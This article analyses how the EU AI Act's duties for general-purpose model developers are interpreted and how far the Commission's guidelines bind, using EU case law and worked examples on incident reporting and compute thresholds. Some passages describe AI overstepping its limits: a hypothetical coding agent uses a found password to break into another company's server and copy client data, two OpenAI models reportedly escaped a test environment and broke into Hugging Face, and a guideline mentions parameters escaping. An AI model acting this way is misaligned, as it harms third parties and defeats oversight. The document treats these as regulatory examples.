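# Who interprets the EU AI Act for developers of general-purpose AI models, and which interpretations bind them

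## What the AI Act requires of model developers, and why its words need interpreting

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. As a regulation, it applies directly in every member state. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and has taken effect in stages since then. Most of its text concerns AI systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot or a tool that sorts job applications, and the rules are stricter for products that could do more harm. Chapter V covers the general-purpose models on which companies build those products, and the developers of those models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. It applies to anyone who places such a model on the EU market, wherever they are based.

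The duties are brief. The four extra ones for the most capable models take up about 120 words in English, and several of those words ("adequate", "serious", "undue") have no fixed meaning until someone interprets them. A developer and a regulator can therefore disagree about what the text requires.

### Which models, and which companies

Article 3 contains the Act's definitions. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, reproduces the article with the amendments of July 2026. A general-purpose AI model is defined as one that displays "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can be built into many different products. A large language model is the standard example. A program that only plays chess does not qualify, however well it plays. Article 3 does not specify how much generality is significant,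 and the Commission's guidelines use training compute as a rough indicator. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

Developers have heavier duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk. In a public Q&A, the European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at a given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. The legal test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", which means capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the bar rises as the field advances.

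Because capability is hard to measure, Article 51 adds training compute as a proxy. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once the cumulative compute used to train it exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. A developer can calculate this figure before training ends, so Article 52 can require the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of when the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will.

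A provider whose model is above the threshold may try to rebut the presumption by arguing, with evidence, that the model's specific characteristics mean it exceptionally presents no systemic risk. The Commission may accept or reject the argument. It may also designate a model below the threshold as presenting systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific advisers, using criteria in an annex to the Act. After six months, a provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reassess a designation. The Commission can also change the threshold itself by delegated act, a binding rule that supplements or amends the less essential parts of a law.

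The duties fall on the provider, which is whoever develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model takes on the provider's duties only in exceptional cases, which the guidelines describe.

Placing on the market means the first supply of the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. Many developers never hand over their model but run it on their own servers, inside their own chatbot. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) treats this as placing on the market too, with an exception for purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The exception does not cover models with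 systemic risk. The rule comes from recital 97, part of the Act's preamble, and not from the definition in Article 3, so even deciding when the duties begin involves some interpretation.

### The duties in Articles 53 and 55

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. The current text is on the European Commission's page *Article 53*, part of its online edition of the Act. A provider must write technical documentation covering how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found, and keep it ready for the authorities. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and, in particular, for identifying and respecting rightsholders' opt-outs, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". It must also publish a "sufficiently detailed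 summary" of the training content. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, are exempt from the first two duties unless the model has systemic risk. Under Article 54, a provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk:

- to evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave;
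- to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks "at Union level", whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
- to keep track of "serious incidents" and report relevant information about them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office "without undue delay";
- to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

Both articles also set out ways of proving compliance. A provider may rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard exists. Complying with such a standard gives the provider a presumption of conformity, meaning the law assumes it meets the duties the standard covers. A provider that uses neither must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", a phrase that again uses the word "adequate".

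### One incident, two careful developers

Some of this vagueness is harmless. "Sufficiently detailed" would be too vague to follow on its own, but the same sentence requires providers to use a template from the AI Office, which a developer can fill in.

"State of the art" is harder to interpret. Article 55 requires evaluation methods that are both standardised and up to date, and in AI testing these two aims conflict. By the time everyone has adopted a test, the newest models may have mastered it, while the most informative current test may exist in only one laboratory. What counts as "adequate" cybersecurity depends on the attacker, which Article 55 does not specify. Defences that stop a criminal gang may not stop a foreign intelligence service, and defences that do stop one cost far more.

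"Serious incident" seems to need less interpretation, because Article 3(49) defines it as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

Suppose a customer runs a released model as a coding agent, a program that works through tasks on its own. The agent finds a password in an old file, logs in to another company's server and copies a database of client names and addresses. Staff notice the next morning and delete the copy, and nobody is hurt. Does the model's developer have to report this to the AI Office?

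One careful developer could answer no. The definition is about AI systems, and the system here is the customer's; the developer supplied only a model. The server still works, so there is no serious harm to property. Data protection law does protect a fundamental right, but its obligations fall on people and companies, and no authority has found that anyone breached them.

Another equally careful developer could answer yes. It could argue that Article 55 puts the reporting duty on model providers, so the duty must cover incidents in systems that run on their models, or it would apply to very little. It could add that the definition includes indirect causes, and that data protection law exists to prevent the unauthorised copying of a client database, whether or not an authority has yet found a breach.

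The second developer has the better argument on the first point, because the first developer's reading would leave the duty requiring almost nothing. The arguments about fundamental rights are much more evenly balanced. Reporting every leaked address would overwhelm the AI Office, but waiting for a formal finding might delay a report by a year.

Timing raises the same problem. Suppose both developers decide to report. One sends half a page that afternoon. The other waits five weeks for a forensic study because it thinks it has no "relevant information" or "possible corrective measures" to report until then. Neither has missed a deadline, because Article 55 doesn't set one. The drafters could have included one, as they did with the two-week limit in Article 52.

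This problem has now come up in practice. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had got out of a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Gao reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) that Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur for the AI Act, complained publicly that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. There is a separate dispute over whether the Act covered those models.

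### Who interprets the Act, and in what form

The Commission, the EU's executive, has exclusive competence over general-purpose models, as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) confirms in its preamble. National authorities, which supervise many AI systems, have only a supporting role. The AI Office does this work within the Commission. It has no separate legal identity, and Article 3(47) of the AI Act treats any reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission.

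The AI Board and the scientific panel are advisory bodies. The Board consists of representatives of the member states, and the Commission must take "utmost account" of its opinion when assessing a code of practice. The panel consists of independent experts, who can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model that worries them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) names Jean Carberry as the Board's chair and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as the panel's.

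Outside the Commission, the European standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) write technical standards at its request, and the Court of Justice in Luxembourg has the final say on the meaning of EU law.

Between them these institutions produce several kinds of text that give the Act's words a meaning:

| Text | Who issues it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines of July 2025 | The Commission | Explain whom the duties cover and how the Commission reads key terms |
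| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, July 2025 | Independent experts, in a process the AI Office ran | Offers voluntary measures for meeting Articles 53 and 55 |
| Harmonised standards | The standards bodies | Give technical methods that carry a presumption of conformity |
| Implementing and delegated acts | The Commission | Lay down binding rules where the Act gives it the power |
| Individual decisions | The Commission | Bind the company to which they are addressed |
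| Judgments | The Court of Justice | Settle what the Act means |

The European Commission's guidelines are awkward to rank. On its web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission describes them as not legally binding but adds that they "will guide enforcement".

### When the duties apply

The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026; before then, it could not investigate, order corrective measures or impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. So in December 2026, the provider of a model first released in September 2025 must meet every duty that applies and can be sanctioned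 for failing to, while the provider of a model released in March 2025 still has eight months to comply.

During the year without enforcement, the AI Office received information from providers and held what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with them about how they assess and reduce systemic risks. Most of the relevant providers had signed the Code by then, so much of the practical interpreting probably took place in these conversations, before anyone could impose a fine.

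The Digital Omnibus on AI, usually called the AI Omnibus, amended the Act but left the dates for models unchanged. It is the regulation of 8 July 2026 mentioned earlier, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the enforcement powers began. It is best known for delaying the rules for high-risk AI systems. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 for AI inside regulated products. In Article 113, which sets the timetable, the Omnibus replaces points (a) and (c) and adds a point (d), but does not change point (b), the source of the August 2025 date. In Article 111, it rewrites paragraph 2 and adds paragraph 4, but does not change paragraph 3, which gives older models their extra two years.

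The Omnibus changed Chapter V in one place, removing the Commission's power to approve a code of practice by implementing act and so give it general validity across the EU. Yet Articles 53 and 55 still refer to providers who do not adhere to an "approved" code, although the procedure for approving one is gone. The preamble to the Omnibus refers to codes that the Commission has assessed as adequate, which suggests that "approved" now means this, but a reader has to put the two texts together to work that out.

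The Commission soon began to use its new powers. The AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November, Uuk reports, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. A developer that receives such a request has to decide what "serious incident" or "adequate" means before it can answer. It can consult its own lawyers, the guidelines, the Code and, where they exist, standards, but the Court of Justice may later reject the interpretation it adopts.

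## Four senses in which an official reading can bind

An official interpretation can have legal consequences even when everyone agrees it is not law. Developers take a risk if they ignore the Commission's non-binding guidelines, and so does the Commission. "Binding" has at least four meanings here, so it helps to name each one.

A text may create a *legal duty*, so that a developer commits an infringement if it doesn't do what the text requires. A text may be *self-binding*, so that the authority that issued it must follow it or justify departing from it. It may have *weight in court*, so that judges must consider it, or may treat it as evidence of what a careful company would have done, but remain free to disagree with it. Or it may only be *risky to ignore*, so that nobody has to follow it, but a developer that doesn't can expect more questions from the regulator and more trouble proving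 that it complied with the Act.

The same text can bind one party in one of these senses without binding another party in any of them. The Court of Justice has had to decide case by case whom a text binds and in which senses, because the EU treaties deal only with legal duties.

### Article 288

The basic rule is in Article 288 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2012), which lists five kinds of legal act. A regulation applies generally, binds in its entirety and takes effect directly in every member state. A directive binds member states to a result but lets them choose the means. A decision binds in its entirety, but if it names addressees, it binds only them. Recommendations and opinions "shall have no binding force".

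The AI Act is a regulation, so Articles 53 and 55 create legal duties for every provider they cover. A Commission decision ordering one developer to hand over its test results would create a legal duty only for that developer. Guidelines, notices, communications and codes of practice do not appear in Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Lawyers call these texts, along with recommendations and opinions, soft law.

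Which group a text belongs to depends on its content, whatever its title. The Court has long held that the choice of form cannot change the nature of an act, so a judge has to check whether a text called a "recommendation" really is one. If the Commission published "guidelines" that in substance imposed new obligations, a court could treat them as an attempt to make binding rules, and the Commission would then have to show that it had the power to make them.

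### A recommendation in a national court

The Court set out what judges must do with soft law in the case of Salvatore Grimaldi, an Italian who worked in Belgium between 1953 and 1980. In 1983 he asked the Belgian fund for occupational diseases to recognise his Dupuytren's disease, a hand condition he attributed to the vibration of a pneumatic drill. The fund refused because the disease was not on the Belgian list. A medical expert found that it could count as a type of strain injury on a European list, which the Commission had recommended to the member states in 1962 but Belgium had never formally adopted. The labour tribunal in Brussels asked the Court whether, after more than 25 years, such a clear and precise list had acquired legal force of its own.

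In *Salvatore Grimaldi c/ Fonds des maladies professionnelles* (1989), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a genuine recommendation does not create rights that individuals can enforce in court, because the institution that issues it does not intend to bind anyone, even the states it addresses. The 25 years that had passed since the recommendation was issued did not change this. But national courts must still take recommendations into consideration when they decide disputes, especially where a recommendation helps to interpret national rules meant to carry it out, or is meant to supplement binding EU law.

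The Court gave very little argument for this second half of its answer and did not explain how much consideration is enough. At a minimum, a judge cannot refuse to read the text. Grimaldi could insist that the tribunal consider the European list, but the list gave him no right to compensation.

Guidelines on the AI Act are not formally recommendations, but they supplement a binding EU law in the ordinary sense of "supplement". By the reasoning in *Grimaldi*, a national court applying the Act ought therefore to consider them. A later judgment about a Commission notice makes that less certain.

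### One threshold, two authorities

In 2001 the French state railway, SNCF, and the American company Expedia agreed to sell travel online together and set up a joint subsidiary. In February 2009 the French Competition Authority found that the partnership broke EU and French competition law, and it fined both companies. EU law prohibits agreements of this kind only if they restrict competition appreciably. The Commission had published a notice, known as the de minimis notice, with market-share thresholds below which it considers that an agreement does not restrict competition appreciably. The French authority found that the companies' market shares exceeded the 10% threshold. Expedia argued that the authority had overestimated the subsidiary's share.

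France's highest civil court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the authority could still fine Expedia if the company was right about the figures. In *Expedia Inc. v Autorité de la concurrence and Others* (2012), the Court held that it could, provided the agreement did in fact restrict competition appreciably, which an agreement with an anti-competitive object always does. The notice did not bind national authorities or courts. The Commission had said so in the notice itself and had published it in the C series of the Official Journal, which is for information, not binding measures. A national authority may take the thresholds into account but does not have to. For the same reasons, Expedia could not complain that the French fine breached an expectation based on the notice.

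The notice did bind the Commission. The Commission had published it to show how it would itself apply the prohibition, and the Court held that by doing so it had limited its own discretion and must not depart from the notice. The same market-share figure was therefore self-binding for the Commission but only one factor among several for the French authority. The Centre for Competition Policy (2013) called the finding that the notice did not bind member states unsurprising and uncontroversial. The French court applied the ruling on 16 April 2013, according to Mondaq's *French Supreme Court confirms the ability of NCAs to take action* (2013).

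The "may" in *Expedia* fits awkwardly with the "must" in *Grimaldi*, which the Court did not discuss in *Expedia*. The two can be reconciled because *Grimaldi* was about courts and formal recommendations, while this passage of *Expedia* was about a competition authority and a notice. On that reading, a national court must still consider the Commission's guidelines on AI models, but this is open to argument.

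Of the texts in the four cases, the de minimis notice is probably the most similar to those guidelines, because the Commission used it to set a numerical threshold for a vague legal term. Enforcement differs, however, because any national competition authority can apply EU competition law, whereas only the Commission can enforce the AI Act's duties on model providers. A developer therefore does not face Expedia's problem of having one authority publish the threshold and another impose the fine.

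### When an authority departs from its own text

The leading judgment on texts by which an authority binds itself is *Dansk Rørindustri and Others v Commission of the European Communities* (2005), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. It rests on two general principles of EU law. Equal treatment requires an authority to treat like cases alike unless it has a good reason not to. The protection of legitimate expectations covers people who relied on an authority's assurance to them.

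The companies made insulated pipes for district heating and had run a cartel. The Commission calculated their fines using guidelines it adopted in 1998, after the infringements and the hearings. The companies argued that it had previously started from their sales of the product in question. Under the new method, it started from fixed amounts based on the gravity of the infringement, with likely fines above 20 million ecus (the euro's predecessor) for a very serious one. Some companies had co-operated with the investigation under a leniency notice and said they had done so with the old method in mind.

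The Court of Justice rejected the lower court's reasoning that the 1998 guidelines were not part of the legal framework for fines. It pointed out that an authority may not depart even from its internal rules of practice in an individual case without giving reasons compatible with equal treatment. This applies all the more to rules that an authority publishes for companies to read. When the Commission announces that it will apply such rules, it limits its own discretion, and departing from them risks breaching equal treatment or legitimate expectations.

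The companies still lost. They had relied on the Commission's earlier practice, and companies cannot legitimately expect a situation to last when the Commission has discretion to change it. The leniency notice did protect them, because the Commission had expressly acknowledged in it that companies would rely on it. But the Commission had promised only a percentage reduction in the fine, without committing itself on the amount to be reduced. Two companies had relied on a draft of the notice, which did not protect them because it was clearly a draft.

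The rule against retroactive punishment did not help the companies either, but the Court accepted that published guidelines can count as "law" under that rule. An authority may therefore apply a change in its guidelines to past conduct only if companies could reasonably have foreseen the change at the time. These companies could have foreseen it, because the Commission had always been free to raise fines within the legal maximum, and the Court expects businesses to take legal advice about such risks.

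### Five banks and a text that bound no government

Kotnik, the most recent of the four cases, shows how much pressure a text can exert without creating a legal duty. In September 2013 the Bank of Slovenia found that five Slovenian banks had too few assets to repay their creditors and depositors. The government wanted to support them with public money, which under EU law needs the Commission's approval. The Commission's Banking Communication, which applied from August 2013, set out the conditions for that approval. Before a state paid anything, the bank's shareholders had to absorb losses, followed by its subordinated creditors, who charge higher interest because ordinary creditors are repaid first if the bank fails.

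The Bank of Slovenia wrote off both groups' investments on 17 December 2013, and the Commission authorised the aid the next day. Investors challenged the Slovenian law behind the write-offs. The country's constitutional court observed that the law was meant to put the Communication into national law, so the investors were in effect challenging the Communication. It asked whether the Communication bound the member states.

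In *Tadej Kotnik and Others v Državni zbor Republike Slovenije* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the Commission's state aid guidelines did not bind member states. They limited only the Commission's own discretion. As a general rule, the Commission had to approve proposed aid that met the published conditions. A state could also propose aid that did not meet them. Because the guidelines did not excuse the Commission from considering individual cases, it then had to examine any exceptional circumstances and give reasons if it refused.

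Slovenia, like any other member state, therefore had no legal duty to impose the write-offs. But if a state left them out, both it and the banks it wanted to save would "take the risk" that the Commission would prohibit the aid. A government with five failing banks could hardly run that risk, so the investors lost their money.

The investors also pleaded legitimate expectations. The Court repeated that such a plea requires "precise, unconditional and consistent assurances" from an authorised and reliable source. Earlier in the financial crisis the Commission had approved rescues in which subordinated creditors lost nothing, but it had never assured anyone that this would continue.

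### A developer whose guideline disappears

An invented example shows how these rulings apply to a developer. Consider again the coding agent that copies another company's client database, and suppose the Commission publishes a guideline under which the model's provider need not report this if staff delete the copy within 24 hours and nobody is hurt. In March, this happens with a model made by a company called Brenta. The incident meets both conditions, so Brenta relies on the guideline and reports nothing. In September, the Commission withdraws the guideline and announces that such events are "serious incidents". In October, the same thing happens again, and Brenta still reports nothing. The Commission opens proceedings over both incidents, and a client whose details were in the first database sues Brenta in a Dutch court, arguing that a report would have led to an earlier warning.

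Brenta has almost no defence for its conduct in October. Under *Dansk Rørindustri* and *Kotnik*, it cannot count on the Commission keeping a policy the Commission is free to change, and by October it could have read the announcement. If the second incident had come the morning after the withdrawal, Brenta could have asked for time to adjust. That request might still have failed, because the Court noted in *Kotnik* that an overriding public interest can justify having no transition period.

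Brenta's position is much better for March, because the guideline was in force, was precise, and came from the only authority that enforces these duties. Brenta can argue that the Commission had bound itself and that a fine would defeat a legitimate expectation. It can also argue equal treatment if other developers kept quiet about similar incidents that spring and the Commission took no action against them. Finally, it can invoke the rule against retroactive punishment. Its case here is stronger than that of the pipe makers, who knew that cartels were illegal and were arguing about the size of the fine, because Brenta had the Commission's published view that it was doing nothing wrong.

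The Commission's best answer is that the duty to report comes from Article 55, and that it cannot suspend legislation by issuing a guideline. The Court reasoned similarly in *Expedia*. Because the treaty already prohibited cartels, the principle that penalties must have a basis in law did not require national authorities to treat the notice as binding. But the company in that case was relying on one authority's text against another authority, and the argument is less convincing when it comes from the authority that wrote the text. None of the four judgments settles the matter. Most likely, the Commission could adopt the stricter reading and require Brenta to report the March incident late, but would struggle to defend a fine for not reporting it earlier.

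Much would depend on the guideline's wording. If it had reserved the Commission's right to assess each case individually, Brenta could no longer easily call the assurance unconditional. The Commission can also choose to add protection. The University of Bergen reports that the Commission revised its de minimis notice in August 2014 to match *Expedia*, so that agreements with an anti-competitive object no longer qualify as minor. According to vLex's *Commission Adopts De Minimis Notice For Minor Agreements*, the Commission undertook in the revised notice not to fine companies that had assumed in good faith that they were below the thresholds.

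Suppose instead that Brenta had relied only on a pattern, such as AI Office staff not objecting to similar silences during their technical dialogues with providers. Its position would then be close to that of the pipe makers. A 1980s ruling on production quotas might help it. In that case, the Commission had tolerated excess deliveries for two years, then fined a trader without warning it individually that the tolerance was over. The Court held that the fine went against the trader's legitimate expectation. In *Dansk Rørindustri*, the Court refused to apply that ruling to competition law, where the Commission has wide discretion to set policy. Whether enforcement of the AI Act resembles competition law in this respect is an open question.

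Brenta cannot claim a legitimate expectation against the client in the Dutch court, because the client gave it no assurance. It can only ask the judge to consider the guideline, as *Grimaldi* suggests a judge should. The guideline might persuade the judge that Brenta acted with reasonable care in March, even if the judge finds that the Act required a report all along. If the case reaches the Court of Justice, for instance because the Dutch judge refers a question, that Court will interpret "serious incident" itself and is not bound by the Commission's reading.

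An individual decision would have protected Brenta better than a general guideline, which the Commission can rewrite for everybody. Max-EuP's *Legal Instruments of the EU (Others)* explains that an EU institution cannot revoke a lawful decision in someone's favour, but can revoke an unlawful one at any time, with effect for the future. The Act provides for some individual decisions, such as the formal answer a provider receives when it persuades the Commission that its model presents no systemic risk despite exceeding the compute threshold.

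### Rules without a legislature

Critics object to soft law because it lets an executive steer behaviour without going through the legislature, and because the people it affects have difficulty challenging it in court. The Commission's July 2014 recommendation on online gambling illustrates the first objection. Michal Bobek, an Advocate General (an adviser who proposes a solution to the Court before it rules), quotes the accompanying memorandum in *Belgium v Commission* (Bobek 2017). In it, the Commission explained that it could adopt a recommendation immediately, whereas legislation would have to pass the Council and the Parliament, "which can take time".

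The recommendation set out in detail what a gambling website should display and how many clicks away each piece of information could be. It also invited governments to notify the Commission of the measures they had taken by January 2016. Belgium asked the EU courts to annul it. Belgium argued that the Commission had to show competence in the field even for a non-binding text, because acting without competence upsets the balance between the institutions and between the EU and its members. It also pointed out that the Dutch and German versions, in two of Belgium's three official languages, used imperative wording. The General Court dismissed the action as inadmissible in 2015 because the treaty excludes recommendations from that kind of review.

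On appeal, Bobek argued that this was too simple. He wrote that soft law had proliferated and that some of it had significant legal effects, although it fell outside the division between binding and non-binding rules. He proposed that the courts review any text its readers could reasonably see as setting rules of behaviour. The Court of Justice did not follow him and dismissed Belgium's appeal in February 2018.

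The usual defence of soft law is that it makes enforcement predictable. Without guidelines, the Commission would still have discretion, and companies would have to learn how it uses that discretion from successive fines. In *Dansk Rørindustri* the Court accepted that the guidelines on fines gave companies legal certainty, and in *Expedia* it described the notice as a way of making the Commission's approach transparent. The argument is strong for the AI Act because Parliament and the Council could have defined "adequate" cybersecurity but did not. Without an official reading, companies would realistically have none until the first dispute.

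The argument is stronger for lenient guidelines than for demanding ones. When the Commission publishes a lenient reading, companies can hold it to that reading, which gives them the certainty that defenders of soft law have in mind. When it publishes a demanding one, most companies will comply because a dispute would cost more, and the courts may never decide whether the law required so much. Belgium could at least afford to sue over a text that it was free to disregard. The Slovenian investors did get a ruling on whether the Banking Communication was valid, after the Court rejected the Commission's doubts about whether it should answer the question, but the ruling came in July 2016, two and a half years after the write-offs.

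## What the Commission's guidelines say and whom they bind

The European Commission published its reading of Chapter V, the *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began to apply. The guidelines mainly explain which models the Act covers, which company is responsible for a model, and when the duties begin. The Commission left how to test or secure a model to the Code of Practice.

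### How the text came about

Article 96 of the AI Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying the Act in practice. The Commission consulted the public from 22 April to 22 May 2025 and showed an earlier version to the member states through the AI Board on 30 June. It also took advice from a pool of experts at its Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service.

The Commission's consultation paper proposed a threshold of about 10^22 FLOP for general-purpose models, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the consultation paper and the final guidelines. The final threshold is ten times higher. The Commission explained in a footnote that academic groups and research non-profits had trained several of its original example models purely for research, and that it no longer thought these models typical of what the Act should cover.

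On 18 July the Commission approved, in the words of the covering document, "the content of the draft Communication". The publication page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), offers the guidelines in all 24 official languages and the approval only in English, and it lists no separate act of adoption. The word "draft" gives a lawyer a little room to argue that providers cannot rely on the guidelines, since the Court in *Dansk Rørindustri* refused to protect two companies that had relied on a draft notice. But that notice was clearly still open to change, whereas the Commission presents the guidelines as finished and tells providers that it will base its enforcement of the Act on them.

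The Commission does not appear to have revised the text since. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) gives the publication date as 18 July 2026, probably an error for 2025. The AI Omnibus removed the power to approve a code of practice by implementing act, so the passage describing that power is out of date.

The Commission states in paragraph 9 that the guidelines do not bind providers and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. It adds that it will still base its enforcement on the guidelines, while assessing each case individually. In paragraph 116 it reserves the right to amend or withdraw them, for instance after a ruling by the Court.

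### How far the readings go beyond the Act

Some of the Commission's interpretations restate the Act, and others address questions the Act leaves open. A few arguably add something that Parliament and the Council did not enact.

| Reading | Paragraphs | Relation to the Act |
|---|---|---|
| A model that generates language, or images or video from text, is probably general-purpose above 10^23 FLOP | 17–20 | Fills a gap |
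| A provider that expects to cross 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission before training ends | 30–32 | Restates Article 52, with a new instruction to estimate in advance |
| Safeguards cannot take a model out of the systemic-risk class | 40 | Arguably adds |
| Offering a model by download, in an app or through a chatbot places it on the market | 53 | Mostly restates |
| If a developer has excluded the EU, whoever brings its model in as part of a product becomes the model's provider | 58–59 | Arguably adds |
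| A company that modifies a model becomes a provider above one third of the original compute | 60–64 | Fills a gap |
| A modified version of a systemic-risk model has systemic risk too | 70 | Arguably adds, in a few cases |
| Serious incidents include the theft or escape of a model's parameters | 103 | Arguably adds |

### When a model counts as general-purpose

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model sets no numerical threshold. The Commission concluded that it could not list every capability such a model should have, and that companies needed a test they could check easily. Under its "indicative criterion", a model is general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^23 FLOP to train it and it can generate language (text, code or speech) or turn text into images or video.

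The figure comes indirectly from recital 98 of the Act, which mentions models with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) and a large amount of training data. Compute rises with both, so one compute threshold can cover parameters and data together. To set the threshold, the Commission estimated the compute used to train eight unnamed models of very roughly that size and got results between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23.

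The criterion matches the recital only loosely. The model with the lowest result is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, which the recital would cover but the criterion excludes. Another model has only 600 million parameters but meets the criterion because its developer trained it on so much text. A judge who started from the recital could classify both models differently.

The Commission allows exceptions to its criterion. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP to transcribe speech meets the criterion because it produces text, but it is not a general-purpose model if transcription is all it does well. A model below the compute threshold is still general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks competently. Developers therefore have to consider what their models can do as well as how much compute they used for training.

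Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* calls the criterion a "rebuttable presumption", which is stronger than the Commission's own wording. A presumption in legislation shifts the burden of proof to the company, which an indication in guidelines cannot do. The difference matters to a fairly large number of developers. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported in July 2025 that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models at this level of compute and another 126 that might reach it.

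### Counting compute and notifying early

The Act itself sets the threshold for systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times higher, and the two-week deadline for notifying the Commission. Companies allocate computing resources before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before they start. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two-week period begins. If it is below, the provider must keep tracking its compute use, even after release, because the Commission counts the provider's own later training as part of the same model.

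One of the two methods of estimation in the guidelines uses the formula C = N × L × H × U. N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the average share of that speed the chips actually achieve. A developer that runs 20,000 chips for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds), at a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second and 40% utilisation, gets:

C = 20,000 × 7,776,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP

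This run passes 10^23 FLOP in about three and a half hours and 10^25 on its fifteenth day. A developer that waited until 10^25 and then took the two weeks allowed for notification would notify the Commission a month into training. On the Commission's reading, that would be too late. The developer knew its training plan on the first day, so it had to notify by about the time the run crossed 10^25. Article 52 and its recital support this reading well.

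The notification contains the estimate of training compute, to two significant figures, and the method used to produce it. The estimate may be wrong by up to 30%. For many language models, a developer can calculate it by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (fragments of words) and by six. Providers submit the notification through EU SEND, which the European Commission also uses for reports of serious incidents.

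The choice of what to count can matter more than the formula. If a developer generates private training data with another model and keeps the best 10 samples out of 100, it must count the compute for all 100. It need not count safety testing, or failed experiments from which only its staff learned something. It also need not count the training of a "parent" model in distillation, a technique in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. This last exclusion is generous, because Recital 111 counts activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model", which seems to include training a large model in order to distil it.

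### Contesting systemic-risk status

Under the guidelines, a provider can contest its model's systemic-risk status in two ways. It can try to show that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, using actual or forecast benchmark results. Or it can accept that the model has those capabilities but argue that the model presents no systemic risk.

The provider bears the burden of proof. For the first kind of argument, the Commission will ask whether the evidence is "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. Article 52(2) requires only "sufficiently substantiated" arguments, so the word "manifestly" may set a stricter standard. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft of its decision, hear its response and give it access to the file.

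The provider must comply with the systemic-risk duties while it waits for the Commission's answer, and the guidelines set no deadline for that answer. If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission may then reverse its decision.

The most debatable reading in the Commission's guidelines is that a provider's mitigations, whether in place or planned, do not justify exempting a model. This makes good sense for a filter that blocks dangerous questions, because the model still has the capabilities if the filter fails, and an exemption would end the provider's duty under Article 55 to assess and mitigate the risk.

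It is less obvious for safeguards inside the model. Article 52(2) refers to a model's "specific characteristics". If a developer removes virology papers from the training data and the model never learns to help with a pathogen, the resulting lack of capability looks like a characteristic of the model. The Commission strongly advises providers to describe how they selected their training data when they argue that a model lacks high-impact capabilities. A provider would therefore be wise to say that removing the papers limited the model's capabilities, and to avoid the word "mitigation".

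### Who the provider is

Most of the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market are uncontroversial, such as offering it through a cloud service, uploading it to a public repository, copying it onto a customer's computers or building it into a mobile app. But the Commission also counts internal use that is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights, which turns the exception in recital 97 into a positive rule.

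If a developer supplies its model only outside the EU and a customer builds it into a product sold in Spain, the Commission treats the model as placed on the EU market. It considers the developer the provider unless the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use in the EU, in which case the customer is the provider. This is practical because someone has to be responsible for the model, but Article 3 requires a provider to have developed the model or had it developed, and the customer may have done neither.

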